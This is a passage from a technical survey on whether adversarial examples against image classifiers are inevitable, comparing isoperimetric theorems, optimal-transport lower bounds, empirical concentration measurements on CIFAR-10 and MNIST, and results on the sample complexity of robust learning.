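In return, it covers Gaussians with a different spread in each direction, many other bell-shaped distributions, and any distribution produced by applying a smooth function to one of these. It also covers spheres. Dohmatob takes $\sigma=1$ for the unit sphere, but at a 1% error rate this makes the bound on the average distance to an error larger than the sphere's diameter. The curvature condition in the same paper allows $\sigma=1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which gives the same rate as Gilmer and colleagues found.

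### Classifiers that make no mistakes

A perfect classifier has no error region to grow. But if it assigns a particular label to at most half of the inputs, the inputs with other labels make up at least half, and that set can grow instead. In the Gaussian case with two labels that meet at $x_1=0$, about 95% of inputs are within distance 2 of an input with the other label.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, extend this to images. They assume that a function called a generator produces each image from a Gaussian vector with $d$ entries, known as the latent vector. The generator has to be smooth. In the simplest case it has a Lipschitz constant $L$. If no label covers more than half of the images, the share of images whose label an attacker can change within distance $\eta$ is at least

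$$1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}.$$

For $\eta=2L$ this is 83%. If we scale the images so that their average length matches that of the latent vectors, that length is close to $\sqrt d$, so the change is small if $L$ is much less than $\sqrt d$.

More labels make the attack easier, because each region is smaller and the images in it are closer to its edge. For equally common labels, the more exact form of the theorem shows that a change of size $L$ is enough to alter the label of at least 68% of images when there are two labels, 89% when there are ten and 98% when there are a thousand.

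The altered images in this theorem are ones the generator can produce. An attacker who can submit any image has more freedom, but the defender can remove most of that advantage by replacing each submitted image with the nearest one the generator can produce. Suppose all generated images closer than $R$ to an original generated image share its label, and the attacker moves the original by less than $R/2$. The nearest generated image is then less than $R/2$ from the altered image and less than $R$ from the original, so it has the same label as the original. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that the limits for the two kinds of attacker are essentially the same.

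They also prove that one change can fool two classifiers at once. If two classifiers disagree on at most 1% of images, and no label is too common, then for at least 81% of images there is a change of size $2L$ that alters both answers. This helps explain why attackers can often develop an attack on their own model and use it against someone else's.

Shafahi and colleagues do without a generator and instead limit how tightly a class may cluster. For images in a cube, where each entry runs from 0 to 1, let $U$ be the highest density of a class, compared with a density of 1 if its images were spread evenly over the whole cube. Suppose the classifier gives that class's label to at most half of the cube. The other half or more, grown by $\varepsilon$, then covers nearly all the volume. The class can have at most $U$ times the remaining volume as its share of safe images, so the probability that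 a random image from the class is already mislabelled, or has an image with another label within $\varepsilon$, is at least

$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

(The formula printed in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* has $2\pi\varepsilon^2$ in the exponent, but the inequality behind it gives only $\pi\varepsilon^2$.)

With a density of 1,000 and a limit of 2 on the size of the change, the result is 99.97%. A change of 2 is small, since opposite corners of the cube are 55 apart in 3,072 dimensions. But capping the density at 1,000 is a severe restriction. If a class used only the darker half of each entry's range, its density would be at least $2^{3072}$, and the formula would guarantee nothing until the limit on the change reached about 26, which is more than the typical distance between two random points in the cube (about 23).

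For an attacker who may change up to $k$ of the $n$ entries by any amount, the corresponding probability is at least $1-2Ue^{-k^2/n}$. With the same density of 1,000, changing 194 of 3,072 entries is enough for 99% of the class.

Shafahi and colleagues also show that proving one vulnerable input exists takes much weaker assumptions than proving that most inputs are vulnerable. If the classifier assigns a class's label to less than half of the cube, and the class occupies at least about two millionths of the cube, then some input in that class is vulnerable to a change of Euclidean length at most 2, whatever the class's density.

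### Small changes to every entry

All these results are much weaker against an attacker who may change every entry by a small amount. Suppose a classifier looks at a single pixel and returns "light" if its brightness is at least 0.5. If images are spread evenly over the cube, an attacker who may change each entry by 8/255 can change the label only when that pixel is within 8/255 of the threshold. That is about 6% of images, regardless of the number of dimensions. So a theorem that covers every classifier on this cube can't show that most inputs are vulnerable to such an attacker.

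A sharper inequality from Shafahi and colleagues still gives a bound when there are many labels. If a label covers a thousandth of the cube and its class is spread evenly over that region, at least 23% of the class is vulnerable at 8/255.

Dohmatob claims much more in a corollary, that the attacker needs to change each of $p$ entries by only about $\sigma/\sqrt p$. The Gaussian example is a counterexample. If inputs have 3,072 entries and the classifier errs whenever the first entry is above 2.33, the corollary implies that changing each entry by 0.11 reduces accuracy to at most 1%. But such a change produces an error only if the first entry is already above 2.22, which is true of 1.3% of inputs, so accuracy under attack is still 98.7%.

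The corollary wrongly treats two attackers as equally strong. Changing every entry by $r/\sqrt p$ moves an input a Euclidean distance of $r$, but an attacker with Euclidean limit $r$ can also put the whole change into one entry. Dohmatob's simulation did not reveal the problem because it tested a classifier that averages nearly all the entries, for which the smaller figure is right.

### What each theorem assumes about the classifier

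The table includes the column I thought was missing from the survey by Bastounis and colleagues, the definition of a successful attack.

| Theorem | Inputs | Condition on the classifier | Definition of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Two concentric spheres | Makes some errors | Error region |
| *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* | Strings of bits, all equally likely | Makes some errors | Error region |
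| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any concentrated distribution | Error rate above $\alpha(b)$ | Error region |
| Dohmatob | Classes that satisfy a transport inequality | Makes some errors on the class | Corrupted instance |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Images from a smooth generator | No label covers more than half of the images | Prediction change |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Classes of limited density on a sphere or cube | The class's label covers at most half of the space | Corrupted instance |
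| Dai and Gifford | All possible digital images, counted equally | The class contains at most half of them | Prediction change |

The theorems that limit only the size of a class also apply to a perfect classifier, but the attacker may succeed by changing the input so much that the new label is correct.

The geometric arguments work with either condition. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that the proof by Fawzi and colleagues also works for error regions, and they give a version of their own theorem for changes of prediction.

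### Counting every possible image

Dai and Gifford count all possible images, so they need no assumptions about where images come from. On the graph of images described earlier, the distance between two images is the number of entries in which they differ. Dai and Gifford call a class "interesting" if it contains at least one image and at most half of all possible images. At most one class can contain more than half.

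Take images of $n$ by $n$ pixels with $h$ colour channels. For every $c>0$, fewer than a share $2e^{-2c^2}$ of any interesting class keep their label under every change to

$$2+c\sqrt h\,n$$

entries. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual ImageNet size, $\sqrt h\,n$ is about 388. Setting $2e^{-2c^2}$ to 1% gives $c\approx1.63$, and the formula then gives about 634 entries, or 0.42% of the image.

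The proof starts with the robust images in the class, those whose label stays the same however we change up to 634 entries. If we add every image within 634 changes of a robust image, the added images must have the same label, so the enlarged set lies inside the class and contains at most half of all images. An isoperimetric theorem for this kind of graph gives a lower limit on how much any set of images grows when we add nearby images in this way. Here, it implies that the enlarged set is more than 100 times as large as the set of robust images, so less than 1% of the class is robust.

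Larger pictures need more changes, but these are a smaller share of the picture:

| Colour image | Entries | Changes after which fewer than 1% survive | Share of entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 92 | 3.0% |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 634 | 0.42% |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 3,145,728 | 2,889 | 0.09% |

If the attacker changes whole pixels instead of single entries, 367 of the 50,176 pixels are enough for the middle row. These figures do not depend on how many brightness levels an entry has, but the figures for Euclidean changes do. With the usual 256 levels, fewer than 1% of the class survive a Euclidean change of 6.3, and that distance falls towards 3.3 as the number of levels grows. For comparison, two random images of this size are about 158 apart.

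### A classifier that nearly reaches the limit

Dai and Gifford show that a better proof can't improve how the bound, which gave 634 above, grows with $n$. They do this by describing a classifier that is almost as robust as their theorem allows. It adds up all the entries and returns 0 if the sum is below half of its maximum and 1 otherwise.

To change a 0 to a 1, the attacker has to make up the shortfall in the sum, and changing one entry adds at most 1. The sum over a random image has a standard deviation of $n\sqrt{h/12}$, or about 112. Like the theorem's limit, it grows in proportion to $n$. Under a normal approximation, about half of the images labelled 0 have a shortfall above 75, so they keep their label after any change to 75 entries. The paper's own proof, which avoids the approximation, guarantees the same result for changes to 46 entries. About 1% of the images labelled 0 keep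 their label after any change to 290 entries.

A classifier that instead counts the entries brighter than one half comes closer still. Each change alters the count by at most one, and the count has a standard deviation of 194. About 1% of the inputs in the darker class then keep their label whichever 500 entries are changed. The true limit for all classifiers at the 1% level is therefore between about 500 and 634.

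Although neither classifier is useful for recognising objects, both are counterexamples to any stronger theorem that covers every classifier. A proof that 50 changes are enough would therefore have to assume more about the classifier or count images differently.

### Nearly all of these images are noise

The theorem gives every possible image the same weight, and nearly all possible images look like static. There are about $10^{362{,}508}$ colour images of 224 by 224 pixels with 256 brightness levels. A classifier that labels all of them must divide the static among its labels, so its "cat" class may be almost entirely static. The remaining 1% could still include every photograph of a cat that anyone will ever take, so the theorem does not rule out a certificate for each of those photographs.

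Suppose the classifier instead gives static its own label. The "cat" class is then much smaller, but the theorem still applies to it, and fewer than 1% of its members survive. Most images in the class are probably so noisy that the cat is only just visible, because there are far more ways to add a lot of noise to a clean photograph than to add a little. It is therefore not surprising that a few hundred changes can hide the cat.

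The theorem shows that most images in the "cat" class are close to an image outside it. It does not cover the static class, which contains more than half of all images, so it gives no reason to think that an attacker can move most static images into the "cat" class with a few changes.

### The bound applies to people too

The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so it also applies to a person. Dai and Gifford describe someone who looks at images and gives each one a label or none, while a computer stores the answers so that the same image always gets the same response. If the person leaves at least half of all possible images unlabelled, which is a safe assumption if static gets no label, then the labelled images form an interesting class. An attacker can turn more than 99% of them into unlabelled images by changing 634 entries in each.

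People would usually notice such a change. The attacker may change 367 pixels, and a line one pixel wide across the image takes only 224. Dai and Gifford illustrate this with a line drawing of a parachute, which changes few pixels but is easy to see over a photograph or static. Erasing the drawing from the static removes the only meaningful thing in the picture, so a person is right to change their answer.

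The result therefore does not support the idea that machines have a defect that people lack. Dai and Gifford argue that a vision system should not be robust to every small change, because people are not, and that it should respond to the same small changes as people do. Current networks do not meet this standard because they react to changes that people can't see, but the theorem does not show that this failure is unavoidable.

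Fawzi and colleagues reach a different conclusion about people because their theorem assumes that images come from a smooth generator with many latent dimensions. If natural images did, small changes to them would fool people too, in any classification task. So if people are robust to small changes, natural images can't come from such a generator, and the theorem doesn't apply to them.

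## Do real data meet the assumptions?

The theorems about most inputs apply to data from spheres, cubes, Gaussian distributions and smooth image generators. Researchers disagree about whether photographs are similar enough to any of these for the conclusions to apply.

People who think adversarial examples are inevitable can point out that very different distributions lead to much the same conclusion. Attackers also keep defeating real networks, as we would expect if that conclusion held for photographs too. And image generators now turn random noise into convincing photographs, which is close to what the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues assumes, although the theorem is informative only if a small change in the noise makes a small change in the picture.

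Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, reply that people recognise objects despite small changes, and that certified classifiers exist. The example of people is weaker evidence than the certificates, because nobody can compute the worst change for a particular person's eyes and brain as an attack program does for a network. LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 81.7% at a Euclidean limit of 0.141, measured on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs that it did not train on, so its certified accuracy on new photographs from the same source is very likely above 80%. If a theorem implies an adversarial risk above 20% at that limit, CIFAR-10 photographs must break one of its assumptions.

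But a change of 0.141 is small, and the isoperimetric theorems predict high risk mostly for larger changes. The dispute remains open for changes that are too large for today's certificates to cover but too small for a person to notice.

### Small volume and separation

Pal and colleagues ask what the data must be like for a robust classifier to exist. Let the inputs be points in a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, with the data far enough from the edge that an attack never leaves the ball. Their condition on a class is that some set $S$ contains all but a share $\delta$ of it and has volume

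$$\mathrm{Vol}(S)\le C\,e^{-n\epsilon}.$$

They call such a class concentrated. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) calls it localized, which avoids confusion with concentration of measure, a property of spread-out data.

The theorem is that if a classifier has adversarial risk at most $\delta$ against Euclidean changes up to $\epsilon$, at least one class is localized. The proof compares two volumes:

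1. Let $A$ be all the inputs that get a certain label, and $S$ the inputs in $A$ that keep it under every change up to $\epsilon$. Then $A$ contains everything within $\epsilon$ of $S$.
2. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality gives a lower limit on how much a set grows when we add everything within $\epsilon$ of it. If $B$ is the whole ball, it gives $\mathrm{Vol}(A)^{1/n}\ge\mathrm{Vol}(S)^{1/n}+\epsilon\,\mathrm{Vol}(B)^{1/n}$.
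3. Since $A$ is no larger than $B$, it follows that $\mathrm{Vol}(S)\le(1-\epsilon)^n\,\mathrm{Vol}(A)$, which is at most $e^{-n\epsilon}\,\mathrm{Vol}(A)$.

For at least one label, $S$ must hold all but a share $\delta$ of the class, or the overall risk would be above $\delta$.

With 3,072 dimensions and $\epsilon=0.01$, the robust inputs fill at most $4\times10^{-14}$ of the region with their label. This need not be a severe restriction on the data, because in high dimensions, making every length 1% shorter removes nearly all the volume. A ball of radius 0.99 fills only about $4\times10^{-14}$ of a ball of radius 1, and a class spread evenly over the smaller ball would meet the condition.

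Being localized is also not enough for robustness, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated. Suppose each class $k$ has a set $S_k$ that contains all but a share $\delta$ of it, and at most a share $\gamma$ of the class lies within $2\epsilon$ of any other class's set. Then a classifier has adversarial risk at most $\delta+\gamma$ if it gives label $k$ to everything within $\epsilon$ of $S_k$, except where these regions overlap. An input in $S_k$ that is more than $2\epsilon$ from the other sets keeps its label, because a change of at most $\epsilon$ cannot move it into their regions.

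Volume plays no part in that construction. Separation does all the work, and small volume then follows from the first theorem.

### Why the theorems do not conflict

Pal and colleagues give an example with two thin plates in the cube of images whose entries run from 0 to 1. Images in class 1 have a first entry within 0.0005 of 0.5, images in class 2 have a second entry in that range, and all other entries are spread evenly. An image in either class is within $2\epsilon$ of the other class's plate with probability $0.001+4\epsilon$. At $\epsilon=0.005$ this is 2.1%, so some classifier withstands changes of size $\epsilon$ on about 98% of images in any number of dimensions.

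Shafahi and colleagues' bound for the cube also applies to the same data. Each plate fills a thousandth of the cube, so its density is 1,000, and their theorem implies that a change of at most 2 is enough to have 99.97% of at least one class misclassified. This is consistent with the earlier result, which is about changes of 0.005.

A second example avoids the theorem's conclusion more thoroughly. On a sphere of radius 1, class 1 surrounds a point $P$, with distances from $P$ spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and class 2 covers the rest of the sphere evenly. The density of class 1 has no upper limit near $P$, so the corresponding theorem for the sphere guarantees nothing. Pal and colleagues put the boundary between labels at distance 0.1 from $P$, but a boundary at 0.75 is much better. In 500 dimensions, fewer than one in a million points of class 2 are within 1.35 of $P$, because nearly all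 of a high-dimensional sphere is about 1.57 from any given point. A classifier with its boundary at 0.75 therefore withstands changes of up to 0.6 on almost every input. That is more than a third of the typical distance between two random points.

Pal and colleagues say their results don't contradict earlier theorems, because those theorems apply only to data that are spread out enough. Their results also concern only whether a robust classifier exists, so they don't conflict with proofs that finding one is hard.

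However, some isoperimetric theorems apply even to data that occupy little volume. A smooth generator with fewer latent entries than the image has pixels produces images that together have zero volume, so they are as localized as data can be, yet the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues still applies to them. Dohmatob's theorem also covers Gaussians that are extremely narrow in most directions. In both cases the classes can touch each other. To show that these theorems don't apply to photographs, one would have to show that the classes of photographs are separated or that photographs violate the assumptions in some other way.

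### Estimating concentration from samples

The theorem in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* depends on how slowly an error region can grow. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tried to measure this in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* by looking for the slowest-growing region in two collections of small images, CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits).

A search over all possible regions would be misleading, because it could choose a tiny region around each of 5% of the sampled images. If no other sampled image were nearby, expanding these regions would seem to add nothing, although it might take in many images outside the sample. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore allowed only simple shapes. For changes to every entry, they grouped the most densely packed images into $T$ clusters, put a box around each cluster, and treated everything outside the boxes as the error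 region. They then adjusted how many images the boxes covered until the error region had the required size and grew as little as possible.

These are their averages on test images over ten runs:

| Images | Limit on the change to each entry | Share in the error region | Share within the limit of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5.7% | 8.1% |
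| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.9% | 18.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.3% | 28.8% |

An adversarially trained network by Madry and colleagues misclassified 12.7% of CIFAR-10 images without an attack and 53.0% with one, at a limit of 8/255. The search found a region that contains 14.2% of images and grows to only 29.2% at the same limit, so concentration cannot explain the rest of the network's failures. On MNIST the network did almost as well as the search. At a limit of 0.3, its error rose from 1.2% to 10.7%, while the region grew from 1.4% to 8.3%.

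For Euclidean changes, the regions hardly grow. On CIFAR-10, one grew from 5.14% to 5.83% with changes of up to 0.49. In a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, an error region of that size would grow to at least 12.7%. For a half-space to grow as slowly as the measured region, the standard deviation perpendicular to its boundary would have to be about 8. This is plausible for photographs, which vary a lot in a few respects, such as overall brightness. A classifier that made errors only on the brightest pictures would be hard to attack, because making a typical picture that bright takes a large change.

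Finding a region that grows to 29.2% shows, apart from sampling error, that the slowest-growing region grows to 29.2% or less. A better search might find one that grows less, so 29.2% is not a minimum risk for all classifiers, although Mahloujifar and colleagues describe it as an estimated lower bound for existing ones. The measurement is therefore good evidence against inevitability but poor evidence for it.

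Sampling error is a real concern, however. At 8/255, the region that grew to 18.1% of the test images grew to only 13.7% of the training images used to find it. The estimate converges to the true value as the number of boxes and images increases, but the theorem that guarantees this asks for at least $T^4$ images. For the 40 boxes used here that is 2.56 million, and CIFAR-10 has 60,000. (A weaker version needs only $T^2$, with slower convergence.)

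The measurement also doesn't account for how close the classes are to each other. Under the error-region definition, changing a cat image into one that really shows a dog is not a successful attack, so the estimate would be the same even if every cat image were close to a dog image. The measurement assumes a classifier that is correct everywhere outside the error region, including where the true label changes, and nobody knows how to train one.

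Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues cite two later estimates. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) searched using half-spaces, the sets that grow slowest under a Gaussian. Zhang and Evans (2022) accounted for uncertainty about the labels. This is sensible because the original search may place its errors on images that any competent classifier gets right, while real mistakes are probably more common on images that people also find ambiguous.

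### A floor from conflicting pairs

Another method measures how close the classes are and assumes nothing about the shape of the data. Suppose a cat photo and a dog photo are so close that an attacker can turn both into the same image. Any label a classifier gives that image is wrong for at least one of the originals. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) turns this observation into an exact formula for the lowest possible adversarial risk.

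With equally common classes, we pair each example of one class with an example of the other. A pair costs 0 if the attacker can make its two members identical and 1 otherwise. If $C$ is the lowest possible average cost, then

$$\min_f\;\text{adversarial risk}(f)=\frac{1-C}{2}.$$

Optimal transport is the problem of pairing two distributions so that the total penalty is as small as possible. For a finite set of examples, the floor on error is the largest number of conflicting pairs that can be chosen without using any example twice, divided by the number of examples.

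Suppose four inputs lie on a line. Those at 0 and 0.5 have label A, and those at 0.3 and 1 have label B. Two inputs conflict if the distance between them is at most twice the attacker's limit.

| Attacker's limit | Conflicting pairs | Most pairs with no input in common | Lowest possible risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 0.5 and 0.3 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 0.16 | 0.5 and 0.3; 0 and 0.3 | 1 | 1/4 |
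| 0.25 | The same two; 0.5 and 1 | 2 | 1/2 |

At a limit of 0.16 there are two conflicts, but both involve the input at 0.3, so one error is enough. For example, a classifier that returns A below 0.7 and B from 0.7 up is wrong about 0.3 but right about every changed version of the other three inputs. At a limit of 0.25, the pairs 0 with 0.3 and 0.5 with 1 both conflict and share no input, so every classifier must fail on at least one input from each pair.

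The formula treats the original label as correct, so the floor applies even to a classifier that makes no errors without an attack. If the designer can only use a certain kind of classifier, the floor is still valid but may be too low.

For two Gaussian classes with opposite means, Bhagoji and colleagues show that a linear classifier achieves the lowest possible error under attack. Suppose each class has a standard deviation of 1 in 101 independent entries. The means are 2 and −2 in the first entry, and 0.1 and −0.1 in each of the others. Without an attack, the best classifier uses all the entries and errs on 1.3% of inputs. An attacker who can change every entry by 0.1 can cancel the difference between the classes in the last 100 entries. The most robust classifier ignores those entries and errs on 2.9% of inputs under attack and 2.3% without one. The original classifier would err on 4.5%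 under attack. Robustness is therefore quite possible on these data, though the most robust classifier loses some ordinary accuracy.

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) continues this approach with more formulas for the lowest error under attack, and with bounds that depend on the geometry of each class in high dimensions.

With more than two labels, larger groups of images matter as well as pairs. Suppose three images with different labels are the corners of a triangle whose sides all have length 1. An attacker who can move each image by up to 0.55 can make any two of them identical, but not all three. A classifier that answers with probabilities can then split its answer between the two possible labels, giving the correct one a probability of one half. At 0.58, the attacker can make all three identical, and the average probability of a correct answer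 can't be above one third.

In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, García Trillos and García Trillos (2025) credit Dai and co-authors (2023) with describing such conflicts as a hypergraph, a network whose links can join more than two points. Also in 2023, García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim connected the problem to a form of optimal transport with several distributions. The 2025 paper extends the lower bounds to other losses, including cross-entropy, which most networks minimise in training.

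### What the floors show for real images

Bhagoji and colleagues computed floors on the loss for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), and compared them with the losses of the best robustly trained networks. The networks' losses were above the floors, and the gap grew with the attacker's limit, most of all on CIFAR-10. Conflicts between the sampled images therefore explain only part of the networks' failures, which agrees with the result from concentration.

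García Trillos and García Trillos ran a smaller test on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, with 50 images of each. The floor rose with the limit. It rose smoothly when the limit applied to Euclidean distance, and in steps when it applied to the change in each entry, because distances between digits then cluster around certain values. They considered only conflicts among at most two or three classes. Leaving out larger conflicts can only make the floor too low, and including three-class conflicts made little difference at small limits.

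The floor for a sample may be far below the floor for the population it came from. Suppose we give each of an image's 3,072 entries a random brightness and label the image by tossing a coin. No classifier can be right about more than half of new images made this way, even without an attack. But two such images are about 22.6 apart, and in a sample of 10,000 practically no pair is within 20. So the sample has no conflicts at any limit below 10, and its floor is zero.

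On average, the floor for a sample is no higher than the floor for the population, because it comes from the best classifier for that particular sample. A high floor in a large sample is therefore good evidence that robustness is limited, though the floor for any one sample can be too high by chance. A low floor is weak evidence that robustness is possible. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that Bhagoji and colleagues do not establish how the transport cost in their samples relates to the cost in the population.

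The same problem arises when researchers measure the distance between the closest differently labelled images in a dataset to show that the classes are separated. The coin-toss images would easily pass that test. A certificate on new images avoids the problem because the designer fixes the classifier before seeing them. For CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean limit of 0.141, LipNeXt's result shows that the population's floor is at most about 20%.

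### What happens when images get larger

The isoperimetric theorems are mainly about what happens as dimension grows, but MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore took three sets of large pictures and made smaller copies of each, so that the dimension changed while the subject stayed the same. VegSeed has 4,500 pictures of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, and Food-30 has 15,000 pictures of dishes in 30 classes. ResynthDB has 17,411 artificial pictures, and the task is to tell which of ten generators made each one.

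They first tested whether the classes are localized. For each class, they rotated the axes to fit the data, put a box around all the images and computed its volume. They report $\lambda=-\ln(\text{volume})/n$, so the typical side of the box is $e^{-\lambda}$, compared with 1 for the cube of all images. Converted in this way, the averages are:

| Images | One class, 32 × 32 | All classes, 32 × 32 | One class, 96 × 96 | All classes, 96 × 96 |
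|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Food-30 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| ResynthDB | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The theorem for the cube is useless here because the boxes are so small. For an average VegSeed class at the smallest size, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues gives a positive risk only if the root-mean-square change per entry exceeds about 0.50, which is more than it takes to turn any picture a uniform mid-grey.

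The growth of $\lambda$ with image size is less certain. A box has no volume if there are fewer images than dimensions, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues flipped, rotated, cropped and otherwise altered the originals to get at least 30,000 images per class. Images at 96 × 96 have 27,648 dimensions, almost as many as there are images, which makes a box look too thin in many directions. For 30,000 independent Gaussian points with no structure, this effect would raise $\lambda$ by about 0.36 between the two sizes, a small part of the 2.1 rise measured for VegSeed. But the effect may be larger for VegSeed, because it has only 300 originals per class and a hundred versions of one photograph are far from independent.

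The table also shows that the box around a whole collection shrinks almost as fast as the box around one class. Much of the shrinkage comes from what all the pictures have in common, and the measurement does not rule out overlap between the boxes of two classes.

In the second experiment, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked 192 networks, one for each combination of four designs, four training methods (ordinary training and three defences), four image sizes and three image collections. For each network, they recorded the mean squared change per entry at which the attack succeeded on 90% of the images the network had labelled correctly. The next table shows the most robust network at the smallest and largest image sizes. It gives the root-mean-square change in brightness steps of 1/255 and the corresponding Euclidean distance.

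| Images | Change per entry, 64 × 64 | Change per entry, 400 × 400 | Distance, 64 × 64 | Distance, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 steps | 1.7 steps | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 4.5 steps | 1.9 steps | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 2.2 steps | 0.4 steps | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The change per entry falls in every row, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as images get larger. This is a fair conclusion if visibility depends on the change to each pixel. But the total distance rises, whereas in the theorems for the cube a fixed Euclidean distance is enough at every size. If a fixed distance were enough for these networks, the mean squared change would have fallen by a factor of 39, but it fell by factors of about 15, 6 and 23.

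Attackers needed a somewhat larger change to get a particular wrong label than to get just any wrong label. On VegSeed, the mean squared change was 3.8 times as large at 64 × 64 and 2.3 times as large at 400 × 400. The paper proves that this difference becomes negligible in high dimensions, but the proof assumes a limit on density that the paper's own measurements of localization call into question.

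Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the data or the design of neural networks makes large images more vulnerable. One construction suggests that a large number of dimensions is not enough by itself. A classifier for pictures of 256 × 256 pixels can replace each block of 4 × 4 pixels with its average and pass the result to a network for 64 × 64 pictures. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so an attacker needs at least as large a mean squared change to fool this combined classifier as to fool the small network alone. On VegSeed, fooling the best small network required nine times the mean squared change that fooling the best 256 × 256 network did. The combined classifier should come close to that, though its small network might need retraining because the experiment shrank its pictures by a different method. The combined classifier would probably be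 less accurate on unaltered pictures, since the networks for small images typically were.

Nobody has measured the distance between whole classes of natural images, only between samples of them. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it generally intractable to test whether real images meet the separation condition of Pal and colleagues. The concentration estimates they cite cover only low-resolution images, so nobody can yet use them to determine how the slowest-growing error region changes as pictures of the same subject get larger.

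## Claims about learning from finite data

The isoperimetric theorems and the floors from conflicting pairs are about which classifiers exist. A designer also has to find a good one, usually from a limited number of labelled examples. A perfectly robust classifier may exist even though no set of examples, however large, is enough to identify it.

The yes-or-no forms from earlier give a simple case. Suppose boxes 1 and 2 are always both ticked or both empty on the forms people submit, and the correct rule is either "accept if box 1 is ticked" or "accept if box 2 is ticked". Both rules give the same decision on every form the designer collects, so collecting more forms doesn't help tell them apart. But if an attacker changes box 1, the rules disagree about the altered form, and whatever the classifier decides is wrong under one of them. The classifier's adversarial risk is therefore at least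 one half under at least one of the two rules. Yet the correct rule has an adversarial risk of zero under the error-region definition, because it decides every form correctly.

### No class is learnable for every distribution

The example comes from *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019), which extends it to almost every class of rules. The paper requires a learner to work for every rule in the class and every distribution of forms. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner must output a classifier whose adversarial risk is below $\epsilon$. The number of examples may grow only polynomially in $n$ (the number of boxes), $1/\epsilon$ and $1/\delta$. The learner's running time is unlimited, and its classifier need not belong to the class.

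Suppose the attacker may change one box and succeeds if the classifier is wrong about the altered form. The theorem is that such a learner exists only for trivial classes, which contain at most two rules that give opposite answers on every form. The proof needs two rules that agree on nearly all the data:

1. Any non-trivial class contains two different rules, $c_1$ and $c_2$, that agree on some form. Change that form one box at a time into a form on which they disagree. Just before the first disagreement there is a form $z$ on which the rules agree, although one more change separates them.
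2. Choose a distribution in which each box that matters to either rule has the same value as in $z$ with probability $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is tiny.
3. The examples then nearly always match $z$ in all those boxes, so they have the same labels whichever rule is correct.
4. A new form nearly always matches $z$ too, so an attacker can make the rules disagree about it with one change. Writing $R(h,c)$ for the adversarial risk of a classifier $h$ when $c$ is the correct rule, every $h$ satisfies

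$$R(h,c_1)+R(h,c_2)\;\ge\;R(c_1,c_2)\;\approx\;1.$$

With 100 relevant boxes, $\eta=10^{-8}$ and 10,000 examples, there is a 99% chance that every example matches $z$. The learner then cannot tell the rules apart, and its average adversarial risk is close to one half for at least one of them.

Gourdeau and colleagues use a distribution in which every form can occur. A learner with enough examples would eventually see the rare forms that separate the rules, but the number it needs grows faster than any polynomial. A distribution that always produced $z$ would defeat a learner with any number of examples, but that result would depend on the other forms being impossible.

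The learner has unlimited time, so the obstacle is a lack of information. In the theorem, the classifier must be right about altered forms even when the data contain nothing like them. A designer who can ask for the correct decision on a form they choose can get the missing information. In the two-box example, one question about a form with only box 1 ticked is enough.

### Rules that are learnable when the data are spread out

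Gourdeau and colleagues also study rules that require certain boxes to be ticked, under less contrived distributions. Suppose a form has 10,000 boxes, every form is equally likely, and two candidate rules each require 40 boxes, with none in common. A random form satisfies a given rule with probability $2^{-40}$, or about one in a trillion, so a million examples will almost certainly all be labelled "reject" under either rule. An attacker who may change 20 boxes can make more than half of all forms satisfy the second rule while still failing the first. Any learner's classifier therefore has an adversarial risk above one quarter for at least one of the rules.

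The isoperimetric theorem for such forms is much weaker here because it covers error regions of every shape. At an error rate of one in a trillion, it guarantees an attacker success on half of the forms only after about 350 changes.

In general, no polynomial number of examples is enough if the number of changes the attacker can make grows faster than $\log n$. A later thesis, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), proves that when all forms are equally likely, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the number of changes.

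However, if the number of changes an attacker can make grows no faster than $\log n$, the textbook procedure FIND-S can learn the rule well enough. When the correct rule is short, the examples include plenty of accepted forms, which reveal the rule exactly. For a form with 1,000 boxes and a rule with ten conditions, about 23,600 examples are enough in 99% of cases. When the rule is long, an attacker can rarely tick enough boxes to make a form acceptable, so a classifier that rejects too many forms is still almost always right.

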